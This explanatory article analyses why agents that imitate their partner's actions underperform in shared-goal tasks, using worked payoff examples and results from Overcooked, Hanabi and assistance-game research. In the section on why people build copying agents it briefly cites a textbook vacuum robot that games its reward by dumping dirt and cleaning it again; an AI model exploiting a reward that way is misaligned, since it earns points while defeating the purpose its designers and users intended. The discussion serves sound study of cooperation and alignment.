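# Why agents that copy their partner's actions underperform in shared-goal tasks

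## What a copying agent is, with a worked example

A copying agent is a program or robot that works beside a person by estimating what that person would do and then doing the same. A code editor that finishes a programmer's line is close to one, and so is a household robot that repeats the chores it has watched. When the person and the agent share a goal, copying often helps, because the person is presumably doing something useful and more of it is useful too. But copying agents tend to help less than they could, and some make matters worse, even when they predict the person perfectly. A few definitions from game theory and machine learning, and an example small enough to work out by hand, will show why.

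### Two players and one score

In a shared-goal task, an agent and its partner receive the same score for what they achieve together. The partner is a human, or a model that stands in for a human during training and testing. Game theorists describe a game with a table that has a cell for every combination of actions. Each cell normally holds a separate payoff for each player, but here it needs only one number, and neither player can gain at the other's expense.

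Two players who share a score can still pick halves of different plans if they choose separately. A single controller choosing both actions would face only an ordinary planning problem. For example, two people carrying a table through a door can tilt it left or right, as long as both tilt it the same way. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) shows more generally that when several joint actions are equally good and each agent picks its own part independently, the outcome can be arbitrarily bad.

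A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, written $\pi(a \mid s)$ for action $a$ in situation $s$. The support of a policy is the set of actions to which it gives more than zero probability. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built an assistant that helps people put up houses in the video game Minecraft. In essence, they define the joint score of a human policy $\pi_H$ and an assistant policy $\pi_A$ as

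$$J(\pi_H, \pi_A) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1}\, r(s_t, a^H_t, a^A_t; \theta)\right]$$

Here $r$ is the number of points the pair earns at step $t$, $\theta$ is the goal, $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later points count for less, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over everything left to chance. A best response is an assistant policy that maximizes $J$ with the partner's policy fixed, so it is always defined relative to a particular partner. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) defines the best response, for any number of players, as a set, because several policies can tie for the highest score.

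The goal $\theta$ in that formula need not be visible to both players. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game with identical payoffs in which the human knows the reward function and the robot has to work it out. Researchers now call this an assistance game. The goal is one example of hidden context, which is any fact that guides the partner's choice but that the agent cannot observe. A wet floor that only the partner can see can be another.

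### Predicting what the partner will do

A copying agent's policy is an estimate of its partner's policy, however well or badly that policy performs. The usual way to get this estimate is behaviour cloning, which trains a model by supervised learning to predict a person's action from the situation. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), describes four steps: the engineer collects demonstrations, picks a type of model, picks a loss function that measures how far the model's predictions are from the recorded actions, and adjusts the model's parameters to minimise the loss.

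Where the person chooses from a finite list of actions, a common loss is the log-loss. For $N$ recorded pairs of situation and action, and a model with parameters $w$, it is

$$L(w) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_w(a_i \mid s_i)$$

A term in this sum is zero if the model gave probability 1 to what the person did, and it grows without limit as that probability shrinks towards zero. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, show for the case of two actions that minimising the log-loss amounts to maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the recorded actions most probable. The same holds for longer lists. If the person's true probabilities are $q$ and the model predicts $p$, the average loss is

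$$-\sum_a q(a)\log p(a) = H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$$

The entropy $H(q)$ measures how variable the person is, and no prediction can change it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures the mismatch between $p$ and $q$, and is zero only when they are equal. So with enough data and a flexible enough model, behaviour cloning learns the person's own probabilities, without using the score $r$ at any point.

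One of the best-known early cases is ALVINN, a driving system from 1988 that Osa and colleagues describe. A small neural network learned to map camera images to steering angles from recordings of a human driver. Systems like this are prone to covariate shift, in which small errors carry the vehicle into positions the driver never demonstrated, where the errors get worse. Engineers can address this by collecting more demonstrations in the places where the learner ends up. But covariate shift is a failure of prediction, and copying causes problems in shared-goal tasks even when prediction is flawless. ALVINN also replaced the driver, whereas an agent in a shared-goal task works alongside its partner.

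A human model predicts what a person will do, and it can be learned from data or built by hand. An agent can use these predictions with or without copying the person. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people over 18 building sessions and trained human models on the recordings. They combined one of these models with a planning algorithm to make a simulated partner, then trained an assistant to earn the highest shared score alongside it. They also had a cloned model build 10,000 houses, deleted the goal from the records, and trained a network to predict the builder's actions without it. They used that network as a second assistant, which is a copying agent in the strict sense: it took the action it predicted the human would take next when it was confident, and otherwise mostly held still. With the simulated partner, the copying agent built 2.3% of the house on average, and the assistant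 trained for the shared score built 26%. The two assistants differ in training method as well as in aim, so the gap does not isolate the effect of copying.

The same experiment included a third assistant, which imitated an experienced player who had played the helper in half of the recorded sessions. It built 2.9%. This assistant was not copying its partner, because the person it imitated was already doing the helper's job. The low figure may be due as much to scarce data as to imitation, since there were only nine sessions to fine-tune on.

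### Three kinds of copy

People use "copying" for at least three different rules, and they can lead to quite different behaviour.

A frequency copy matches how often the partner takes each action overall. If the partner sweeps on six days out of seven and waters the plants on the other, the agent does the two tasks in the same proportions but picks the days at random.

A situation copy matches what the partner does given what the agent can see. Behaviour cloning produces this kind. If the agent sees $o$ and the partner also sees some hidden context $h$, the copy is an average over what the agent is missing:

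$$\pi_A(a \mid o) = \sum_h P(h \mid o)\, \pi_H(a \mid o, h)$$

Arbital's *Against mimicry*, a page from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's writings on AI control, addresses the worry that the human has inputs the machine lacks. Christiano answers that these will be "naturally absorbed into the prediction problem", since the machine can predict the human from whatever its own sensors provide. This is correct as a claim about prediction, and the average above is the best forecast available, but that does not establish that acting on it is good.

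A last-move copy repeats the partner's previous action and needs no data or training. A famous example is tit for tat, which Anatol Rapoport entered in Robert Axelrod's two computer tournaments around 1980. It cooperates in the first round and then repeats the opponent's previous move, and it won both tournaments. But those tournaments used the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player has a separate payoff and a reason to exploit the other. Copying the opponent's moves in that game gives the opponent a reason to cooperate. In a shared-goal task, both partners already share the same score, so the partner doesn't need that incentive.

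If the partner waters the plants every Monday and on no other day, the copying rules can produce very different schedules. A frequency copy waters on about one day in seven, at random. A situation copy with a calendar waters on Mondays, and a last-move copy that repeats the previous day's chore waters on Tuesdays.

### Why people build them

Demonstrations are often the easiest data to get. Osa and colleagues point out that experts can show how to do a task even when they don't know how to program it, and Gammelli and colleagues add that demonstrating a task can be safer than letting a robot learn it by trial and error. For many tasks, demonstrations already exist. Laidlaw and colleagues observe that the public code on GitHub amounts to an enormous set of demonstrations of people solving programming problems.

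Copying also spares the designer from writing a reward, which is easy to get wrong in ways an agent can exploit. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues repeat a textbook case about a vacuum robot that earns points for cleaning up dirt. Its best policy is to repeatedly dump the dirt out and clean it up again.

The remaining attraction is that the agent's behaviour stays familiar. Christiano calls the agent a "copycat" and says its main advantage is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do", which would rule out most catastrophes in a way anyone can understand. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Imitation-based agent*, gives much the same reason, that a reference human plainly would not do many of the bad things to fear from an AI that pursues goals.

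Christiano nonetheless concluded that the idea has a serious flaw. In his example, a person stacks blocks successfully 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and knocks the pile over the other 5%. A robot can knock the blocks over exactly as the person does, but needs ten seconds to stack them. By many natural measures of likeness, the robot's best imitation is to knock the pile over every time, because the person sometimes does that but never takes ten seconds to stack the blocks. Anyone would prefer the slow success. The promise of familiar behaviour therefore holds only as far as the machine can do what the person does, and Christiano thought the sensible fallback was to maximise either outcomes or a rater's judgement of the actions.

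### Wanting coffee and fetching it

Copying a person, adopting their wants and helping them lead to different actions, though they are easy to confuse. Suppose a robot watches someone go to the coffee machine every morning. A robot that copies will go to the machine at the same hour and pour itself a cup. A robot that adopts the person's wants will try to get coffee for itself in any way that works, and may leave none for the person. A robot that helps will bring the person a coffee.

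The example comes from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who were concerned that a robot might adopt a person's desires as its own. A robot can use inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer a person's reward function from their behaviour, to learn that the person values coffee. "But we don't want the robot to want coffee!", they write. They instead give the robot one fixed objective, the human's reward, and have it use what it learns about coffee to serve that objective.

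In the talk *How Not To Destroy the World With AI*, Russell (2023) returned to the example and distinguished common goals from indexical ones. When a goal is common, such as painting a wall or slowing climate change, everyone is pleased whoever does the work. Indexical goals, such as drinking coffee or becoming ruler of the universe, are tied to the individual who has them. An agent that picks up indexical goals by imitating people could do great harm as it grows more capable, and Russell concluded that "imitation learning is not alignment."

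The worry about coffee doesn't apply in a shared-goal task, because any point the agent earns is also a point for the partner, so adopting the partner's wants amounts to helping. These are close to the best conditions copying could have. Even here, copying differs from adopting the partner's wants, because the agent reproduces the partner's actions without considering the score they were meant to earn.

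### Parts and a saw

We can calculate the difference using the example of a small workshop. In each round, an order arrives for a red or blue part, with equal probability. The floor is dry in 80% of rounds, whatever the colour of the order. The partner knows the colour of the order and whether the floor is dry, but the agent knows neither. They act at the same time, and each action adds its own points to the shared score.

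The agent can fetch a red part, fetch a blue part, bring a crate that holds both, or use a fast saw. The part that matches the order adds 1 point, and the other part adds 0. The crate adds 0.8 whatever the order. The saw adds 2 on a dry floor and subtracts 10 on a wet one. The partner has the same choices and scores. It uses the saw when the floor is dry and fetches the matching part when the floor is wet, which is the best anyone could do knowing both the order and the state of the floor.

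| Action | Red order, dry (40%) | Blue order, dry (40%) | Red order, wet (10%) | Blue order, wet (10%) | Average if one sees neither fact | How often the partner does it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch red part | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 10% |
| Fetch blue part | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 10% |
| Bring crate | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0% |
| Use fast saw | 2 | 2 | −10 | −10 | −0.4 | 80% |

Three totals follow.

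| Who acts, and how | Sum | Points per round |
|---|---|---|
| Partner, knowing order and floor | 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 | 1.8 |
| Agent that copies the partner's frequencies | 0.8 × (−0.4) + 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 | −0.22 |
| Agent that always brings the crate | 1 × 0.8 | 0.8 |

The agent's best response is to bring the crate every time, since no other action has a higher average and mixing actions only earns a weighted average of what each one earns. The partner never brings the crate, so the copying agent never does either, and it would do better to stand idle. Including the partner's own 1.8 points, the pair earns 2.6 points a round when the agent always brings the crate and 1.58 when it copies the partner.

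The copying agent has an average log-loss of about 0.64 (using natural logarithms), the lowest possible for a predictor that sees neither the order nor the floor. The agent that always brings the crate has an infinite log-loss because it assigns probability zero to every action the partner takes.

The comparison favors the crate in one respect, because working out the best response requires knowing the scores and the chances, while copying requires only a record of what the partner did. The 10-point penalty is also an invented number. If the penalty for sawing on a wet floor were less than about 3.6 points, copying would score higher than choosing the crate.

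The three kinds of copy perform the same in this workshop. The agent sees nothing that a situation copy could use, so that copy reduces to a frequency copy. A last-move copy also averages −0.22, because the previous round's order and floor have no bearing on the present ones. The order of play, however, matters a great deal. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a repeated game much like this one, with a common reward and a changing state that only the human observes, but their assistant sees the human's action before choosing its own. If the workshop agent also saw its partner's move first, it could simply repeat that move and would then saw only on dry floors and fetch only the right part. Copying would earn the full 1.8 and be the best response.

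## Duplicating the partner's work instead of complementing it

In most joint work, an agent's best choice depends on what its partner is doing. The workshop was an exception because each action earned its own points. When one person is washing the dishes, a second person adds little by washing too, but a lot by drying. A copying agent tends to wash, because that is what its partner would do.

### Two jobs and two workers

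Suppose a team has two jobs and scores a point in each round only if someone does each of them. The partner takes job 1 with probability $p = 0.9$ and job 2 otherwise. The agent takes job 1 with probability $q$, and has to choose before it can see what the partner has chosen. The pair covers both jobs when the two choose differently, which has probability

$$p(1-q) + (1-p)q = p - (2p-1)\,q$$

An independent copy takes job 1 with probability $q = 0.9$, just as its partner does, so the pair covers both jobs in 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of rounds. The best response is to always take job 2, which raises this to 90%. Even an agent that knows nothing about its partner and picks a job by coin toss does far better than the copy, with both jobs covered in 50% of rounds.

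The copy's rate, $2p(1-p)$, is at most 50%, while the best response's rate, the larger of $p$ and $1-p$, is at least 50%. The gap grows as the partner becomes more consistent. A partner that always took job 1 would be the easiest to complement, but its copy would never cover both jobs. Better prediction doesn't help the copy either. If a lamp signals which job the partner should take, and the agent can see it too, a situation copy predicts the partner perfectly and duplicates its work in every round.

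A policy $\pi$ is a best response to itself if the joint score satisfies $J(\pi, \pi) \geq J(\pi, \pi')$ for every alternative $\pi'$. In the two-job game, the only policy that meets this condition is the coin toss, which favors neither job, and it does so only because every reply to it earns the same 50%.

The result changes if the load is so heavy that both workers have to be on the same job.

| What the agent does | Success when the team needs both jobs covered | Success when both must do the same job |
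|---|---|---|
| Copies the partner independently | 18% | 82% |
| Always takes job 1 | 10% | 90% |
| Always takes job 2 | 90% | 10% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% |

Copying is nearly right here. It falls short of 90% because the agent, like its partner, occasionally switches to job 2, but doesn't time its switches to match the partner's. If both could see the lamp, the copying agent would succeed every time.

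Copying therefore works when the two must act alike and the agent can see what determines the partner's choice, and it fails when their roles differ. Many real policies fall between these cases because they depend on where a person is standing. If someone always takes the nearer job, an agent at the other end of the room can copy that rule exactly and end up with the other job. A copying agent duplicates more of its partner's work when their situations look more alike.

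### Five kitchens

For the founding experiment on this question, Carroll, Shah and colleagues built a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen (*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, 2019). The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup, tip it into a dish and carry it to the serving hatch. Each soup earns the pair 20 points.

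The five kitchens differ in the kind of coordination they need. Cramped Room is so small that the cooks easily collide. In Coordination Ring they share a narrow loop and have to travel round it in the same direction, so matching the partner's movement helps. Asymmetric Advantages places one cook well for filling pots and the other for delivering soup. In Forced Coordination a counter separates the cooks, so only one can reach the onions and dishes and only the other can reach the pots and the hatch. Counter Circuit is another loop, where passing onions across the middle works better than carrying them round.

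Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people recruited online and kept between 12 and 17 games per kitchen, each about 1,200 time steps long. They split the games randomly into two halves and used behaviour cloning to train a human model on each. The agents' designers could use one model. The other stood in for a human at test time, and the agents never trained with it.

The study compared four kinds of agent. Two trained without human data, one in self-play and the other in a population of three agents that practised with one another. The third was the clone itself, used as a copying agent. The fourth trained with the clone as its practice partner, using reinforcement learning, which improves a policy through trial and error.

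When paired with the simulated human, the copying agent generally scored in the middle. The agent trained against the human model did better, while the self-play and population-trained agents, which scored extremely well when paired with themselves, struggled even to equal the copying agent. To find out how much room for improvement was left, Carroll and colleagues also trained an agent directly against the simulated human used in the test, and the copying agent scored far below it.

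The self-play agents lost points through rigid habits. In Asymmetric Advantages they used only the top pot, and stood waiting for its soup while the human filled the bottom one. In Coordination Ring they kept trying to go round one way and collided with the human until the human gave way. A clone of human play has less of this trouble. Unlike the independent copy in the two-job game, it also received the other cook's position as input and was trained on data from both cooks in each game. It could therefore learn what people do when someone else is already at the pot, which probably explains much of its respectable performance.

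Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online, each of whom played all five kitchens with one kind of agent. The agent trained against the human model scored significantly higher overall than the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population-trained agent (p < 0.01). It scored higher in three kitchens and about the same as the better of the other two agents in the remaining two. This analysis excludes 41 games that were broken or in which the person was not trying to cooperate. When those games are included, the lead over the self-play agent is not quite significant (p = 0.06).

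No one in that study played with the copying agent, so the evidence that it would underperform with real people is indirect. The trained agent and a human sometimes outscored two humans, and an agent that copies people can rarely do better than they do. The inference is reasonable, but the direct evidence that copying underperforms in these kitchens comes from simulated partners.

### Training against a human model

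The method that won is simple to describe. The designer first records people and clones them, then freezes the clone and places it inside the simulator as the second player. If $T$ gives the chance of each next situation under the rules of the game, and $\hat{\pi}_H$ is the clone's policy, the agent now faces

$$P(s' \mid s, a^A) = \sum_{a^H} \hat{\pi}_H(a^H \mid s)\; T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^A)$$

The partner's choices are now part of the kitchen's behavior, like the cooking time of the soup. This leaves a one-player problem, which ordinary reinforcement learning can handle. The agent plays many games, and the algorithm raises the probability of actions that led to higher shared scores than expected. In the two-job game, this process would drive $q$ to zero without anyone telling the agent to take job 2.

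Agents that began training beside a competent clone often never learned to cook, because the clone earned points without them. So Carroll and colleagues started with self-play and gradually replaced it with the clone. In Cramped Room, the agent played only with itself for the first 500,000 time steps and only with the clone after 3 million. Forced Coordination didn't need this warm-up because neither cook could score there alone.

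The agent learns a best response to the model, which may differ from the best response to the person. In the two-job game, if the partner takes job 1 in 90% of rounds and the model predicts 60%, the best response is still to take job 2 every time, so the error does no harm. If the model predicts 40%, the best response to it is job 1, and the pair covers both jobs in only 10% of rounds. With an agent that copied the same faulty model, the pair would cover both in 58%. Optimising against a model can therefore still work when the model misjudges how strong the partner's habit is, but it can do worse than copying when the model is wrong about which habit the partner has.

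Carroll and colleagues saw something like this when they replaced reinforcement learning with a planning algorithm in two of the kitchens. The planner did well when it had the exact model of the simulated human. When it had the other clone instead, it often fell into a loop with its partner that lasted for the rest of the game, and they scored little or nothing. Every player had been made deterministic to reduce the computation needed for planning, so no random move broke the loop. The clones were also poor in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, the kitchens where Carroll and colleagues thought wrong expectations had hurt the trained agent's performance with real people. A clone's small errors can also build up during play, and a frozen clone doesn't adapt to the agent as people do.

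Clones seem to miss some of the ways people divide the work. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) measured each player's share of the deliveries and of the onions handled in three of the kitchens. The human players' shares covered a wider range than the clones' did, so an agent trained only with the clone would have had no practice with some of those divisions.

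A weak clone can be much more useful as a practice partner for training another agent than as a player itself. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) tested this in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a top score of 25. Players see everyone's cards except their own and rely on hints from one another, and three mistakes reduce the score to zero. The simulated humans came from more than 100,000 two-player games, but the agents' designers could use only 1,858. A clone trained on those 1,858 games averaged 2.12 points with the simulated humans, while an agent trained as a best response to a clone of this kind averaged 19.41.

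Duplicated work probably isn't why the clone did badly, though. It had so few games to learn from that it made mistakes in unfamiliar positions, and such mistakes are very damaging in Hanabi. Clones trained on the full collection scored about 19 points when paired with themselves. After some reinforcement learning that kept them close to human play, they scored 22.76 with their own copies and served as the simulated humans in the test. A best response to a clone of the full collection scored 22.59 with these simulated humans, no better than their own copies did. Hanabi players need to interpret hints by the same conventions, so the game is much like the version of the two-job game where both players must do the same thing. A skilled copy in Hanabi is therefore close to a best response to itself.

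Agents trained as best responses to clones have also done well with real Hanabi players. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), people played with such an agent and with human experts who had more than 500 hours of practice, without knowing which was which. They scored higher overall with the agent, but experts clearly did better with other experts than with the agent.

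### Training without human data

Carroll and colleagues had considered another explanation for their result. A clone is erratic, so training with one may help because it exposes the agent to more situations, not because the clone resembles a human. They thought this unlikely, partly because their population-trained agents had seen several partners and still did badly, though that population had only three members.

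Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, tried a much larger pool of training partners. Their method, fictitious co-play, trains 32 self-play agents separately, so that each develops its own habits. It saves copies of each agent at the start, middle and end of training, so the pool also includes beginners and average players. A new agent then learns a best response to the whole pool. Because it can't count on any one habit, it has to respond to what its partner is doing.

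In a study with 114 people, pairs that included this agent delivered significantly more soups than pairs that included a best response to a clone (p < 0.001), and people preferred it as a partner. With a simulated human, the agent and its partner delivered an average of 10.6 soups a game, but only 4.7 when Strouse and colleagues left the saved beginners and average players out of its training. One participant said that some partners seemed to choose a role and keep to it, "allowing me to take the other role", and found this the most efficient way to work.

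The comparison put methods that use human data at some disadvantage, because Strouse and colleagues had recorded only five games per kitchen and used half of them for the clone that served as a training partner. But the result was similar in Hanabi, where the best two-player agent tested by Dizdarević and colleagues used no human games and averaged 21.04, ahead of the best response to the small-data clone.

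None of this revived copying. Fictitious co-play still computes a best response and only changes the partners it responds to.

### Clones as test partners

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, count more than 700 papers that use Overcooked to study cooperation with unfamiliar partners. Some, such as *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions* (2025), still train a best response to a clone for comparison. But recent work mostly uses the clone to stand in for the human during testing.

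Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026) describe a current example, an agent called PASD, in *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration*. Its upper level picks one of a few learned skills, and its lower level carries it out. During training, PASD earns extra reward when a skill looks similar across partners and distinct from the other skills. They tested it with a clone and then with 19 people, comparing it with an earlier two-level method called HiPT. The table gives average points.

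| Kitchen | HiPT with clone | PASD with clone | HiPT with people | PASD with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 93.1 | 150.0 | 80.0 | 118.2 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 66.3 | 112.5 | 136.4 | 198.2 |
| Coordination Ring | 77.5 | 105.6 | 46.0 | 60.0 |
| Counter Circuit | 35.0 | 44.4 | 40.0 | 62.5 |
| Forced Coordination | 25.2 | 43.8 | 20.0 | 35.0 |

Fictitious co-play came second to PASD in every kitchen when paired with the clone, but it was not tested with people. The better of the two methods was the same with the clone as with people, but the scores matched much less closely. PASD earned more with the clone than with people in Cramped Room, and far less with the clone in Asymmetric Advantages. Ahmad and colleagues also built some division of labour into the training reward. In every kitchen except Forced Coordination, the agent lost 20 points whenever its partner delivered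 a soup, which cancelled the shared reward and pushed the agent to make the deliveries itself.

Zhang and colleagues varied the kitchens as well as the partners. They trained a pool of self-play agents across computer-generated kitchens, then trained a new agent with partners from that pool and had it predict the next state of the game as a side task. With cloned partners in the five standard kitchens, where it had never trained, the new agent scored higher on average than every other method, including those trained in these kitchens. It also scored highest with 73 people in two kitchens, Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit.

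In one of their examples of complementary work, the agent is holding an onion, the nearer pot contains one onion and the farther pot contains two. With a well-trained partner, the agent usually drops its onion in the nearer pot, since the partner is likely to bring the last one. With a beginner, it tends to walk to the farther pot and complete that soup itself. A copying agent has no reason to make this distinction, because it aims to do what its partner would do.

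Neither study included a copying agent among the agents it evaluated, so the newer results provide little direct evidence of how copies perform. Clones are also imperfect stand-ins for people. According to *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024), Overcooked clones trained on little data stay in one spot most of the time. An agent paired with such a clone scores by doing both jobs alone, so the test shows little about whether it can share them. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (2026) reports that Hanabi clones picked up the common conventions but missed rarer habits that distinguish human players from machines.

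### When an agent learns about its partner

An agent trained to maximize a shared score has a reason to learn about its partner only if its own best action depends on the partner. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies et al., 2025) tested this in Overcooked by giving an agent an extra action that assigned its partner a job, either preparing ingredients or serving soup. The partners differed in how fast they did each job. The agent had a memory but was not instructed during training to model anyone.

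The agent learned to give partners the job they were faster at, including partners it had never played with. Mon-Williams and colleagues could also decode the partner's speeds from the agent's memory with a simple linear classifier, which became more accurate as the game went on. When they replaced the partner halfway through with one that had the opposite strengths, the agent switched the new partner to the other job and soup production recovered.

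They then trained an agent with the same variety of partners but no control over who did what. Its memory held much less information about the partners' speeds, even less than the memory of an agent trained with a single partner. The "only" in the title is a little strong, since some information remained. In a further experiment, agents could not see their partner and observed only their own position, what they were holding and the reward. After training with partners of varied competence, they still averaged 9.43 soups a game. Similar agents trained with one partner averaged 5.8, and agents without a memory averaged 1.08.

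## Useful actions the partner has never tried

An agent wastes effort when it duplicates its partner's work. A copying agent can also underperform when the two never get in each other's way, because the most useful thing it could do may be something its partner never does. The crate in the workshop was an example of this.

### The support limit

Behaviour cloning adds up the log-loss over the actions a person took. An action the person never took in some situation has no term of its own in that sum, and can only affect the loss by taking probability away from the actions that do. Suppose a clone matches the person perfectly and then gives a small probability $\varepsilon$ to an untried action, shrinking the others in proportion. Its average loss in that situation rises by

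$$-\log(1-\varepsilon) \approx \varepsilon$$

Training therefore pushes $\varepsilon$ towards zero. It pushes just as hard whether the action would earn a thousand points or lose them.

Let $v(a)$ be the average number of points that action $a$ earns the agent in some situation, and let $S$ be the support of the partner's policy there. A perfect copy earns

$$\sum_{a \in S} \pi_H(a)\, v(a) \;\leq\; \max_{a \in S} v(a)$$

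The left side is an average over the partner's actions. A modified copy that always picked the best of those actions would reach the right side but go no higher, because it could not take a better action outside $S$, a restriction called the support limit.

A neural network rarely gives any action a probability of exactly zero, because its last step usually converts scores into positive probabilities. The agent can therefore occasionally take a useful action its partner never tried, but it can also take bad actions the partner never tried, and more training data makes both rarer.

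A partner may never have tried a useful action because they didn't think of it, can't perform it, or have no use for it themselves, even though the agent does.

### Actions nobody thought of

In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with 1,155 people using a game in which each player chose ten moves through a network of links worth between −50 and +400 points. The best plan was to accept losses early, because players who avoided them could not reach the 400-point links.

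Of the 600 people who played in groups without machines, one discovered this plan, and four others learned it from that person. A reinforcement learning program found it in under five minutes. People's odds of taking a path with three losses were only about 0.3 times those of a matched random player, so they were avoiding the part of the game where the points were, not just missing it by chance.

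People were capable of carrying out the plan. In another 15 groups, three of the first eight players were trained programs, and later players could watch a high scorer's moves before playing. In each of these groups, someone in the next generation used the plan, and in nine groups people were still using it in the last generation.

The figure of one in 600 is a poor guide to how often people miss good ideas in general, because Brinkmann and colleagues built the game around a known human tendency to avoid losses, and the program practised on 1,000 networks while the first human players practised on six. But it does show that a record of human play can contain few or no examples of a good plan. Nobody trained a clone on these games, but a clone would presumably have used the plan very rarely, because only five of the 600 people did.

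According to Google DeepMind's page on AlphaGo, the Go program first learned from thousands of expert games and then improved by playing against versions of itself. In its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, it played a move that had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used, and that move helped it win. If this figure describes expert play, a program that only copied experts would almost never have made the move. Lee won the fourth game with the help of an equally unlikely move, so people do find such moves, but a program that copied ordinary expert play would miss that one too.

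### Actions only the agent can perform

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the person and a staple is worth $1-\theta$. Only the person knows $\theta$, which is between 0 and 1. The person first makes two staples, two paperclips, or one of each while the robot watches. The robot then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips, or 50 of each. The robot makes ten more items if it makes both kinds, whereas the person makes two items whatever the mix.

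A person with $\theta = 0.49$ very slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 2 × 0.51 = 1.02 to this person and one of each is worth 1.00, so the person makes two staples and gains 0.02 points. A robot that treats this as an expert's choice can conclude only that $\theta$ is below 0.5. If it started by treating every value as equally likely, its average estimate is now 0.25. At that value, 90 staples would be worth 67.5 and the mixed batch 50, so the robot makes 90 staples. They are worth 0.51 × 90 = 45.9 to the person, which is 4.1 points less than the 50 the mixed batch would have given.

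This robot infers a preference and then maximises, so it is not a copying agent. Its inference is reasonable, since 90 staples would be the right batch for most people who make two staples. But a robot that copied the person's preference for a single kind of item would also make 90 staples, and no amount of data would correct it. Experts make one of each only when $\theta$ is exactly 0.5, so a record of their choices would contain practically no mixed batches. Yet the robot's mixed batch is best for anyone with $\theta$ between 4/9 and 5/9, which is one person in nine if all values are equally likely.

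The person can prevent the loss by making one of each. The work itself is slightly worse, but it gives the robot much better information.

| The person makes | Worth to the person | The robot then makes | Worth to the person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

In general, starting with two staples brings a total of $92(1-\theta)$, and starting with one of each brings 51. These totals are equal at $\theta = 41/92$ (about 0.446). By symmetry, the person should make one of each whenever $\theta$ lies between 41/92 and 51/92.

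Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulated navigation task. An expert demonstrator drove straight to the most valuable spot on the map and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. Another demonstrator chose routes partly for what they would teach, and visited both of the valuable areas. Across 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences, the robot lost less reward when it acted alone after the second kind of demonstration.

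Arbital's page on mimicry suggests another way to get the agent's own actions into the data, which is to have the person operate the agent by remote control. Someone with $\theta = 0.49$ operating the office-supply robot would choose 50 of each. Many machines are too hard for a person to steer, so Christiano suggests giving the operator an AI that handles the basic motions. The agent then learns from the person and that AI working together, which gives it a wider range of actions to copy than the person could produce alone.

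### Actions only the agent needs

The partner in the workshop could bring the crate at any time but never does, because it knows which part the order calls for. Suppose the agent can now see whether the floor is dry, but still can't see the order. On dry days a situation copy uses the saw, as its partner does. On wet days the partner fetches the matching part. The copy has seen the partner fetch red and blue equally often, so it picks one at random.

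| Who acts, and how | Sum | Points per round |
|---|---|---|
| Copy that sees the floor | 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0.5 | 1.70 |
| Agent that saws on dry days and brings the crate on wet ones | 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0.8 | 1.76 |
| Partner, who also knows the order | 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 | 1.80 |

Now that the copy can see the floor, it no longer makes disastrous mistakes with the saw, but it still loses 0.06 points a round because it never brings the crate. More records of this partner would not recover that loss. Every wet day adds another example of the partner fetching a single part, which strengthens the copy's tendency to do the same.

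The loss is small because the partner knows both facts, chooses well and could bring the crate. The crate therefore can't be worth more than the 1 point the partner gets by fetching the right part. The copy averages 0.5 on wet days, so an action that a fully informed partner doesn't need can add at most 0.5 on those days, or 0.1 a round overall. This limit doesn't hold if the partner has never thought of the action or can't perform it, because then we can't infer its value from the partner not using it.

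It also disappears if the agent is clumsier than its partner, like Christiano's block-stacking robot, which can't match the person's quick stacking. The person could stack slowly too, but has no reason to. Let $x$ be the probability that the robot stacks slowly, so that it knocks the blocks over with probability $1-x$. Since the person knocks them over in 5% of trials, the chance that the two do the same thing in a given trial is

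$$0.05\,(1-x)$$

which is highest when $x = 0$, meaning that the robot fails every time.

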